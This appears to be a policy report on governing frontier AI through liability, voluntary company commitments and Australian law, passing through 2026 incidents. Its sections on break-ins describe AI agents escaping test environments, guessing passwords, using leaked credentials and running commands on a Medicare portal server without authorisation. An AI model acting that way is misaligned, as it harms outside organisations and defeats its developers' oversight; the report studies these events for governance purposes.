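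These would make a developer pay for the risk of a catastrophe when a related, smaller accident happens. Suppose that releasing a model creates a 2 per cent chance of a $100 million accident and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $100 million, nearly all of which the developer could never pay. To make it face that cost, a court would add

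punitive damages = expected harm from the catastrophe ÷ chance of the smaller accident = $100 million ÷ 0.02 = $5 billion

to the $100 million in ordinary damages. Before the release, the developer would expect to pay 2 per cent of $5 billion, or $100 million, which matches the harm it might otherwise ignore.

The size of the award depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. An expert who put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10 million would get $50 million instead of $5 billion, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between the two figures. The award is also 50 times the ordinary damages, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times or more would be constitutional.

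Punitive damages might also lead developers to prevent the wrong harms. A developer could stop its agents causing small, visible accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely, and it would then never have to pay. Weil acknowledges this problem and would allow punitive damages only where the cheapest way to prevent more of the smaller harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. That limit is sensible, but it gives the court another technical question to decide. And if no smaller accident comes before a catastrophe, no developer will have paid for the risk in advance.

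Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability mainly as a "gap-filler" until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability deals directly with the core problem, because it makes developers bear the cost of risks they would otherwise impose on others. It also leaves developers to find the best precautions, which is an advantage while officials know so little.

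In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil says that current American law is not enough because it requires provable negligence and limits punitive damages. Judges could adopt strict liability themselves by treating frontier AI as abnormally dangerous, but compulsory insurance would almost certainly need a statute.

### A reason to promise less

If courts use safety promises against the companies that made them, companies may make fewer promises. Suppose a developer would earn $20 million in goodwill by promising to test every new model for three months. The developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that competition will force it to break the promise, and that a lawsuit would then cost $500 million. The promise has an expected legal cost of $50 million, so the developer would do better to say that it "aims to test thoroughly", even if that earned only half the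 goodwill.

Silence is also safer under the law on misleading conduct. Participants in the Australian Treasury's review observed that a false statement is easier to prove than a misleading omission. A business does not have to disclose everything its customers would find useful, and nobody can reasonably expect it to disclose what it does not know. A developer that never tests for a danger may therefore have nothing to disclose.

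Plaintiffs can also use a developer's candour against it in court. Florida is trying to show that OpenAI knew about ChatGPT's dangers, and it quotes the company's 2023 report on GPT-4, which said that the model might give advice on committing crimes. The eight states that sued in October similarly cite OpenAI's admissions about a hacking incident. A lawyer who reads those complaints might well advise a developer to publish less about its next model.

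There is no direct evidence yet that AI developers have cut their promises for this reason. The closest precedent is the large platforms' retreat from the European disinformation code before it gained legal backing, though politics may explain part of that. Less is lost if companies drop only the promises they never meant to keep than if a careful developer stops publishing a test. Other developers could then no longer copy the test, and courts would have less industry practice to rely on in negligence cases.

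Negligence law partly offsets the advantage of promising nothing, since a developer that makes no promises still has to take reasonable care. Governments could also protect some disclosures from use in lawsuits. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of damages suits, so that investigators can look for causes without deciding who pays. A similar rule for AI incidents would need legislation, as would a duty to publish safety information, which would prevent developers from staying silent.

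### Which frontier risks liability can reach

Liability works best when the harm is visible, the victim can trace it to a developer and the developer can pay.

| What happens | Can victims trace it to the developer? | Can the developer pay? | Likely force of liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot encourages a user to harm himself | Often, from saved conversations | Yes | Strong if courts accept that the chatbot caused the harm |
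| A developer's own agent breaks into another company's systems | Yes, if someone detects it | Usually | Fairly strong |
| A criminal uses a model in a cyberattack | Seldom | Usually | Weak |
| An intruder steals a model and someone later misuses it | Only with evidence of the theft | Perhaps not | Weak |
| A model helps someone start a pandemic | Perhaps never | No | Very weak |
| A developer skips a promised test and nothing happens | Nobody has suffered a loss | Not applicable | None, unless it misled customers or investors |

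Computer-crime law may help when an agent breaks into a system, but it usually requires intent, which is hard to show if nobody told the agent to break in.

Liability for smaller harms can still reduce some of the larger risks, because the same precaution may prevent both. A developer that keeps its agents inside their test environment to avoid lawsuits from companies they might hack also makes it harder for a more dangerous model to escape. Strong security protects both customers' data and the model itself. But testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon prevents hardly any everyday harm, so ordinary lawsuits give a developer little reason to do it.

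## How AI companies have kept their voluntary commitments

Developers have promised to run some of the tests that lawsuits do little to encourage. Seven companies promised the White House in July 2023 that they would look for dangerous abilities in their models. Eight more made the same promises that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Many of them also signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and in September 2026 six developers signed a new White House accord on audits and internal controls. These promises have been in force long enough to judge them by the four tests of uptake, compliance, additional effect and durability, although the evidence on additional effect is thin.

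### How companies scored on the White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, carried out the first comprehensive check of the 2023 promises. The companies had made eight commitments:

- attack their own models to find dangerous abilities, a practice known as red-teaming;
- share information about risks with governments and other companies;
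- protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft;
- reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
- mark the audio and images that their models generate;
- report publicly on what their models can and cannot do;
- study the risks that AI poses to society;
- use AI to help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Wang and colleagues split these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had met each one by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the team settled the rest by discussion. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement. For example, the commitments did not explain what a company had to do to protect children.

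| Company | Share of the 30 indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft | 83% |
| Google | 80% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| The other ten companies | 13% to 53% |
| Average of all 16 | 52% |

Apple came last, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven scored zero on this commitment, and none met all three of its indicators. It is among the most important commitments because anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards.

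Wang and colleagues counted only what a company had published about itself, so the eleven companies that scored zero on weight security may still have protected their weights. The companies had never promised to publish evidence, except on public reporting, and they have good reason to keep their defences secret from thieves. If all eleven had secretly met every indicator on weight security, the average score there would have been 85 per cent instead of 17. Some of the eleven also develop few models of their own. But each indicator had been publicly met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much risk.

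The scoring was generous in other places. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-generated content, many of them because they made no models that produce audio or images. That commitment covered four of the 30 indicators, so a company could gain 13 percentage points without doing anything. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platform prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

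An earlier check suggests that companies did little to keep some of the promises they were credited with keeping. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported in 2024 that the reward schemes of Google, Microsoft and Meta did not cover important problems, such as tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules. The independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told Transformer that the commitment was worded so loosely that such schemes arguably still complied. He also found that OpenAI's scheme excluded problems with its models altogether. A few months later, Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks on this commitment, so either OpenAI had improved its scheme or Wang and colleagues applied an easier standard.

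The scores are even weaker evidence that the promises changed anything, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, took the top six places, and companies that signed in July 2023 generally did better than those that signed later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first companies to sign did so because their business practices already suited the commitments. The study recommends that signatories report on their progress after six months, partly to show which actions they would not have taken without the commitments.

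### Which companies published a safety framework

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because the companies promised to publish a framework by a deadline. METR's list of twelve published frameworks covers ten of the sixteen original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two frameworks came from Magic and Nvidia, which joined later. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu were still missing from the list ten months after the deadline, though METR may have left out documents that those companies would call frameworks.

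Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks when the Seoul summit opened. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, the month of the deadline. Elon Musk's xAI produced only a draft in time, and it took six months to publish the final version it had promised within three.

Five companies without a framework all published one in the same month, just as the deadline arrived, and they are very unlikely to have done so without the commitment. This is some of the best evidence that a voluntary AI commitment changed what companies did. It affected companies that were following the field's practice, because the three developers that had set that practice needed no prompting.

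*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52 per cent. Hardly any developer had quantified the risk it would accept, although the Seoul signatories had promised to define the point at which risk became intolerable. The criteria are a demanding outside standard, so a company could score badly and still have kept its promise to publish a framework.

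The signatories also promised to be open about how they applied their frameworks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a report on its safety testing until about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise, and Google said it was meeting its public commitments. The Seoul text set no deadline for such reports, so both sides could claim to be right.

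### What changed in the frameworks

All three leading developers revised their frameworks in 2025, and Anthropic revised its framework again in 2026. Three of the six revisions below made some promises clearer or stronger but weakened others.

| Revision | Weaker | Clearer or stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Warns that it may not adopt safeguards if rivals do not | Recommends a level of security for each dangerous capability; covers models that deceive their developers |
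| Anthropic, March 2025 | None of note | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May relax safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them; drops persuasion as a tracked risk | Adds research on models that hide their abilities or undermine safeguards |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Leaves the most sophisticated insiders out of a security standard | None of note |
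| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | None of note | Adds a threshold for harmful manipulation; extends reviews to some internal uses |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Drops its promise to stop alone if safeguards fall behind | Adds regular risk reports, public safety goals and some outside review |

Under its clause about rivals, OpenAI said it would relax a safeguard only after confirming that the risks had changed, announcing the adjustment publicly, and judging that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are better than none, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules instead, for example by restricting political campaigning.

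In May 2025, Anthropic made a small but badly timed change to its security standard for models that might help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. The standard had covered theft by insiders, but the revision excluded the most sophisticated insiders, including those working for a foreign state. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. People who distrust voluntary codes predict that companies will loosen requirements in this way just before a model has to meet them. In Anthropic's favour, it recorded the change publicly, and hardly any organisation can reliably stop a trusted employee who works for a foreign intelligence service.

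Anthropic made a much more important revision in February 2026. Since 2023 it had promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards had not caught up, whatever its competitors did. It replaced this promise with a plan for what it would do alone and a list of what it thought the whole industry should do. According to *Time*, it would now delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

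Anthropic gave three reasons. Tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. American politics had turned against regulation, which the company had hoped its example would encourage. And no company could alone meet the strictest requirements, such as defending model weights against the most capable governments. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, also told *Time* that stopping made little sense while competitors continued.

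Defenders of voluntary codes could accept the first reason, that the science is immature, as a case of a company learning from experience. The other two reasons support the critics. Anthropic gave up the promise because rivals would not stop, but the promise had been valuable because it would hold in that situation. The new risk reports are a real gain in openness, but they do not replace a limit.

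### How quickly companies disclosed the 2026 break-ins

In 2026 several developers learned that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, usually during tests of the agents' hacking skills. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Stimson (2026) describes in *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* how an OpenAI model, acting on its own during an internal evaluation, breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI published a detailed account on 26 August, about a month after the break-in became public. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

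Other companies' incidents can be compared more closely, because the same contractor, a security start-up called Irregular, was running the tests. According to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), Anthropic reported that its models had hacked three organisations, and Meta disclosed its own case about a week later, in early August. Irregular said Meta's case involved the same problem with the test environment.

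Google took longer to disclose that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. The model guessed passwords in one case and found login details in a public repository in the other two. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google learned of the hacks at the end of July and judged that they did not require public disclosure. It confirmed them only in mid-September, after The Wall Street Journal asked. Sabin (2026) points out in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google was by then one of the only AI developers that had not disclosed a security lapse.

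Google said nothing publicly for about seven weeks about incidents much like those that Anthropic and Meta had already disclosed. It may not have broken any promise. In 2023 it had promised to share information about risks with governments and other companies, but that commitment did not require it to tell the public about a break-in, so disclosure was left to each company's judgement.

Outsiders also found incidents that companies had not reported. In September OpenAI said its agents had used several American government websites in unexpected ways, but that it had found no sign of a compromise. On the same day Transluce, a lab that evaluates AI, said agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI had been slow to reveal its agent's intrusion into a Medicare portal.

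Anthropic has the best record of volunteering information, and it disclosed a fourth case in September. Reporting more incidents does not necessarily mean that a company has worse security, since a company that reports none may not have looked for them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all scored at least 80 per cent on the White House promises. Their record of publishing safety measures at the end of 2024 did not prevent these failures, although they had some of the most capable models and so more opportunity to fail in this way.

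### The accord of September 2026

These incidents led to new promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to Musk's SpaceX. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the idea and circulated the draft.

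*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the four steps that make up the accord. The accord originally had no timetable, but on 3 December the White House announced dates it had agreed with the companies.

| Step | What each company promised | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Monitor models during training and use, and make sure they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Publish a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
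| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Have an independent body assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the work and receive reports from the teams and auditors | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord has no penalty for a company that breaks it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). To do that, they would need to know what was happening inside one another's businesses, but none of the four steps requires them to publish their auditors' findings. In the American nuclear industry, by contrast, operators could see one another's grades.

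The December deadlines make the accord easier to check, but they demand little. Most require a company to create something or hire someone, which it can do quickly without making its models safer. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Companies will also choose their own auditors and write the standards those auditors apply. Certification under Responsible Care had a similar weakness and no clear effect on emissions.

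The accord is still better designed than the 2023 promises in some respects. It covers fewer companies, nearly all of which train frontier models, so it avoids asking firms to protect weights they do not have. It addresses a failure that had recently occurred and involves the board, whose members have legal duties to the company. The text also allows for governments eventually turning the steps into law.

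However, uptake was poor among the large technology companies. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the others reached agreement. Both companies had signed the 2023 promises and the Seoul commitments. If they also hire outside auditors by early 2027, the accord probably did not cause the signatories to do so.

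### Delays and embedded evaluators

A company that holds back a model gives up revenue and may fall behind a rival, so a voluntary delay is stronger evidence of restraint than a published policy. In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models the day after disclosing its agents' behaviour on government websites. Then, on 28 September, it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model".

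The halt did not keep OpenAI out of the market for long. By November, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, was ranking a successor called GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI may have fixed the problem, which is the purpose of a delay, but outsiders would need to see the safety tests on both models to know.

No incident prompted Anthropic's delay. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making models behave as intended). It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

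The six-week delay may have little practical effect. Smaller-scale research continues, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. But the decision counts against the view that competition makes any unilateral restraint impossible. Anthropic briefly stopped alone in November, even though in February it had withdrawn its promise to do so. Outsiders could have held the company to that promise, but it can end a delay it chose for itself whenever it likes.

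Both companies also gave outside evaluators access. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff members access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. *An update on independent evaluators* explained that Anthropic could not veto METR's reports but could require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

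OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, the laboratory that had reported the attempted hack in September. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the four groups publish independently, but the company can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

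METR's first results from Anthropic show both the value of this access and its limits. On 5 November, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research, a public correction that no outsider could have made from published documents alone. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had reached the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected of future models.

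But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers unable to check METR's conclusion. The comparison with bank examiners also overstates METR's power, because an examiner's agency can order a bank to change what it is doing, while METR can only publish. Bear Stearns's supervisors also had access, but they did not use it to restrain the bank.

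It is unclear how much the White House accord contributed to these arrangements. Both companies announced them within two months of promising to use an outside "auditor or evaluator", as the accord's text is quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. But they may also have been responding to the break-ins or carrying out earlier plans. If their existing evaluators count as auditors, the December deadline will add little at these two companies, which were already the most open to outside scrutiny.

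### Why companies keep some promises

The need to attract customers may explain part of the pattern in Wang and colleagues' scores. All 16 companies published what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Companies scored worst on securing model weights, which customers cannot see. But companies that secured their weights well without saying so would also score badly, so this evidence is only suggestive.

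Employee warnings also matter, but apparently not by themselves. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff warnings about security months before the Hugging Face break-in. The company later halted GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns, but by then a public scandal had made it much more dangerous to ignore them. Staff may have the most influence when their employer already fears for its reputation.

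Legal risk was rising in the same months. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. As Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". European officials were asking both companies about their agents. Any of these could make a board more cautious, even without a new law.

The prospect of a federal AI statute is a less convincing explanation, because such a law seemed unlikely at the time. On the day of the accord, Trump promised not to support guardrails or other limits on AI. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), the task force that now oversees the accord was meant to prevent too much regulation. Congress was at an impasse when OpenAI halted its release the day before the signing.

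The American government can still hurt a developer without passing a statute. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, the administration applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, in June 2026 and forced the company to withdraw them from public access. A developer that has seen this may cooperate with the White House regardless of the state of legislation. The pressure is closer to a threat against a single company than to the general threat of regulation in the economic models, and the company knows less about how to avoid it.

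No study has separated these causes, and doing so would be difficult because the break-ins, the lawsuits, the accord and Anthropic's preparations to sell shares all came within a few months and affected only a handful of companies. Wang and colleagues observe that there is little evidence on whether voluntary or mandatory AI rules work better, because most rules of both kinds are so new.

The most direct evidence about motive is Anthropic's explanation for dropping its promise to stop even if its rivals did not. It cited rivals that would not match it and a political climate hostile to regulation, the two conditions under which critics expect voluntary promises to fail. But a company has an interest in blaming competitors and politicians when it abandons a promise. Neither condition had clearly improved nine months later, when Anthropic delayed its training run.

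## Australia's reliance on existing law and the Medicare portal breach

Australia comes closest to a direct test of governing frontier AI through voluntary guardrails and general law. Its government proposed binding guardrails in 2024 and dropped the proposal in December 2025. Less than seven months later, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website. The breach did little damage, but it showed how long a developer might wait before reporting when it has no clear duty to report, and how little officials could do about it under the laws they had chosen to rely on.

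### How the policy changed

In September 2024 the government published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard with ten guardrails and proposed making a nearly identical list compulsory for high-risk AI. The nine guardrails on both lists covered accountability, risk management, data governance, testing, human oversight, telling people when they are dealing with AI, letting them challenge its decisions, sharing information along the supply chain, and keeping records. The tenth voluntary guardrail asked companies to consult the people their systems affect. The mandatory list would have replaced it with a requirement to formally demonstrate compliance. Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science (2024), gave the public four weeks to comment and said that Australians wanted stronger protections.

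None of the ten headings covered reporting incidents to the government. The first version of the voluntary standard was also mainly for organisations that use AI, rather than those that train models. The compulsory version would have applied to developers too.

In October 2025 the government replaced the standard with its Guidance for AI Adoption, which sets out six practices for businesses: decide who is accountable, plan for AI's effects, manage the risks, share essential information, test and monitor their systems, and keep humans in control. The next month, ministers announced the AI Safety Institute in the Minister for Industry and Innovation's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*.

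The National AI Plan followed in December without the mandatory guardrails, in line with the Productivity Commission's advice to review existing law first. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed reviews of copyright, health care and medical-device software, among others. Reviews like these start from fields that already have rules, so they were unlikely to cover how the law would apply to an agent that got out of control while its developer was training it.

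The policy changed again in mid-July 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised to legislate Australian Standards for AI early in 2027. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* called this a significant change of course. A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would draft the standards. They mostly concerned large data centres, which would have to underwrite their own new power supply, and the rights of artists whose work companies use for training. His announcement, *AI in Australia's interests*, mentions safety only briefly.

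A week later, ministers published a separate list of AI safety priorities. As Fraser (2026) summarises it, the list covered a digital duty of care, privacy reform, workplace safety, consumer risks such as surveillance pricing, and the government's own use of automated decisions. It included no duty specific to frontier developers.

Australia had therefore decided to pass some kind of AI law before anyone there or at OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach. The breach can help explain why the government later added safety duties for frontier developers, but not why it began moving away from reliance on existing law.

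### How the breach came to light

On 23 November 2026 a minister tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct what happened.

Early on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in California), an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the agency Services Australia. OpenAI later said the model was in training and did not have the safeguards the company applies to its public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

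OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach at the time. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it reviewed billions of earlier training and evaluation runs, and by 12 August its security team had recorded the breach. OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September, at a public address for reporting security flaws.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on press reports and OpenAI's statement, the company said it had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give agencies a detailed account. OpenAI also said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The post also reports that Richard Marles, who was acting prime minister for part of September, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that month. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach.

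The government was also slow to respond. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. Its staff began testing OpenAI's claim after the weekend, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber-security agency. The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator did not hear about it until nine days after the email. Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, although the email had offered a briefing. Albanese told the public two days later.

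| Period in 2026 | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | OpenAI and, from the second day, Services Australia |
| 19 to 24 September | 5 days | Also the prime minister's office |

The longest delay came before OpenAI knew what its own agent had done, though most of the criticism was about the company's month of silence afterward.

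### What the agent accessed

OpenAI's security team said in its email of 10 September that the model had used the portal's public interface, without logging in, to run commands on the server. It had read parts of the site's program files and settings, listed other files, and created and read back "a small test file". The team found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data or kept its access.

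*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's statement that the agent had accessed public and non-public files. Prime Minister Albanese also said that it had written files to an internal server. At that point OpenAI had publicly admitted only that its model had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, so *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (Novaknown, 2026) treated the claim about writing files as uncorroborated. The email largely confirms that claim, since OpenAI had told Services Australia about the test file two weeks earlier but left it out of its first public statement. A single test file may still be less than people imagined when the prime minister spoke of files.

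Some security researchers doubted that the agent had needed to hack anything. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, describes a review of archived versions of the site, which found that the site's code directed the statistics service to an endpoint that required no login. The agent might have followed that code to the endpoint. Neither side had released the agent's activity logs.

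These doubts look weaker now than in September. Running instructions on a server and reading its program files go well beyond downloading statistics, even if the interface was open to everyone. Services Australia's testers confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability. OpenAI also conceded in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to".

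Both sides agree that there is no evidence of access to anyone's medical records. Albanese himself described the direct implications as minor.

### Which existing laws applied

The most relevant offence is unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data, which carries up to two years in prison under the federal Criminal Code. A prosecutor has to prove that a person caused the access, intended to cause it, and knew it was unauthorised. Data is "restricted" only if an access control system protects it. Because the endpoint was open, a defence lawyer could argue that no such system protected the files.

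Proving intent is the larger obstacle. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), called AI agents "a poor fit for offences of this kind". An agent is not a legal person and cannot have intent or knowledge in law, so the prosecutor must prove that whoever deployed it had the required intent or knowledge. Hattie thought that would be very difficult when an agent did something its operator had neither directed nor foreseen.

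The Criminal Code lets a court attribute intention to a company whose corporate culture encouraged or tolerated an offence. But the rule depends on an employee or other representative having committed the physical act, and it is unclear whether releasing an AI agent onto the internet would count as such an act. The AI scientist Toby Walsh called OpenAI's security "woeful" and wanted the company prosecuted. Even if he is right about the security, carelessness is not enough to prove this offence.

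Distance was probably less of a problem. Federal computer offences can apply to conduct overseas if its result occurs in Australia. OpenAI also has business interests in the country, including a role in building a very large data centre outside Sydney, according to The Straits Times. Collecting evidence would be harder because the logs of the agent's actions belong to OpenAI. Australian police would need the company's cooperation or help from American authorities.

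In September, Albanese said there would "obviously be legal consequences". By November, the Guardian was reporting that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). When reporters asked whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly.

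Australia's breach-reporting laws put the duty to report on the organisation that was breached. Under the Privacy Act, an organisation that holds personal information must notify the regulator and the people affected if a breach is likely to cause those people serious harm. Services Australia held the data, and nobody found that personal information had been exposed. Even if the Act had covered OpenAI, the company would have had 30 days to assess a suspected breach. OpenAI sent its email 29 days after the date by which it had recorded the incident.

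The rules for critical infrastructure set much shorter deadlines. Operators of assets such as power grids and major hospitals must report a cyber incident with a significant impact within 12 hours and a less serious one within 72 hours. But OpenAI did not operate the portal, and a statistics website would probably not qualify as a critical asset.

These laws are based on the assumption that the breached organisation will be the first to know, but in this case the company responsible for the intruder found out first. In December 2025, the government was already considering a related measure, which would let Services Australia make outside organisations quickly disclose breaches involving government identifiers such as Medicare numbers (iTnews, *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*). That power would have applied to companies that lost such data, so it would not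 have helped here either.

No Australian law clearly required OpenAI to report sooner. Its voluntary promises did not either, because the 2023 commitment to share information about risks with governments set no deadline. A civil claim would have offered little more, because Services Australia's main loss was apparently the cost of investigating and repairing the portal, and it was not a customer that OpenAI had misled.

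### The six proposed duties

On 10 November 2026 Albanese announced six duties for frontier developers and a regulator to enforce them. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) and Bot Mutiny list the same duties. The second column below lists what each duty might have done about the Medicare breach.

| Proposed duty | Possible effect on the breach |
|---|---|
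| Maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment | Could have blocked the agent or caught it early |
| Identify and manage serious risks from models | Could have made OpenAI plan for agents that attack outside systems |
| Rapidly notify the government of incidents | Could have removed most of the 29-day delay |
| Allow independent evaluation of models | Some, but only if evaluators could test internal models |
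| Maintain and publish a safety and security framework | Little, because OpenAI already had a published framework |
| Respond to updated standards and rules as technology changes | None at the time, though the regulator could apply the lessons later |

The duties would apply to developers that build the most advanced models and want to operate in Australia, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). The AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments, and the regulator could impose "significant penalties", though the government has not said how large. The duties would go into the same bill as the planned rules on data centres and copyright. Ministers expect to introduce it in 2027 but have not set a date.

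Much will depend on unsettled details. "Rapidly" could mean 12 hours or 30 days, and the government would also have to decide whether a developer must report an agent's failed attempt to enter a system, such as the one at the Institute of Health and Welfare. Albanese did not directly say whether the June incident would have breached the new laws.

On the same day, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review it had commissioned in September. It did not release the review, and Albanese suggested this was for national-security reasons. One recommendation was to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that would cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents.

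Another proposal was to explore protections for developers that disclose incidents and near misses, similar to the existing "Limited Use" rules. Those rules restrict how agencies may use what a company voluntarily tells them about a cyber incident. Such a protection would make disclosure less risky in court, but it would need limits so that a company couldn't escape punishment for recklessness by reporting it.

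The review also asked officials to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) explains that a company would commit the offence if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Prosecutors would no longer have to prove that anyone intended the break-in. Australia already has a similar offence for foreign bribery, with a defence for companies that had adequate procedures.

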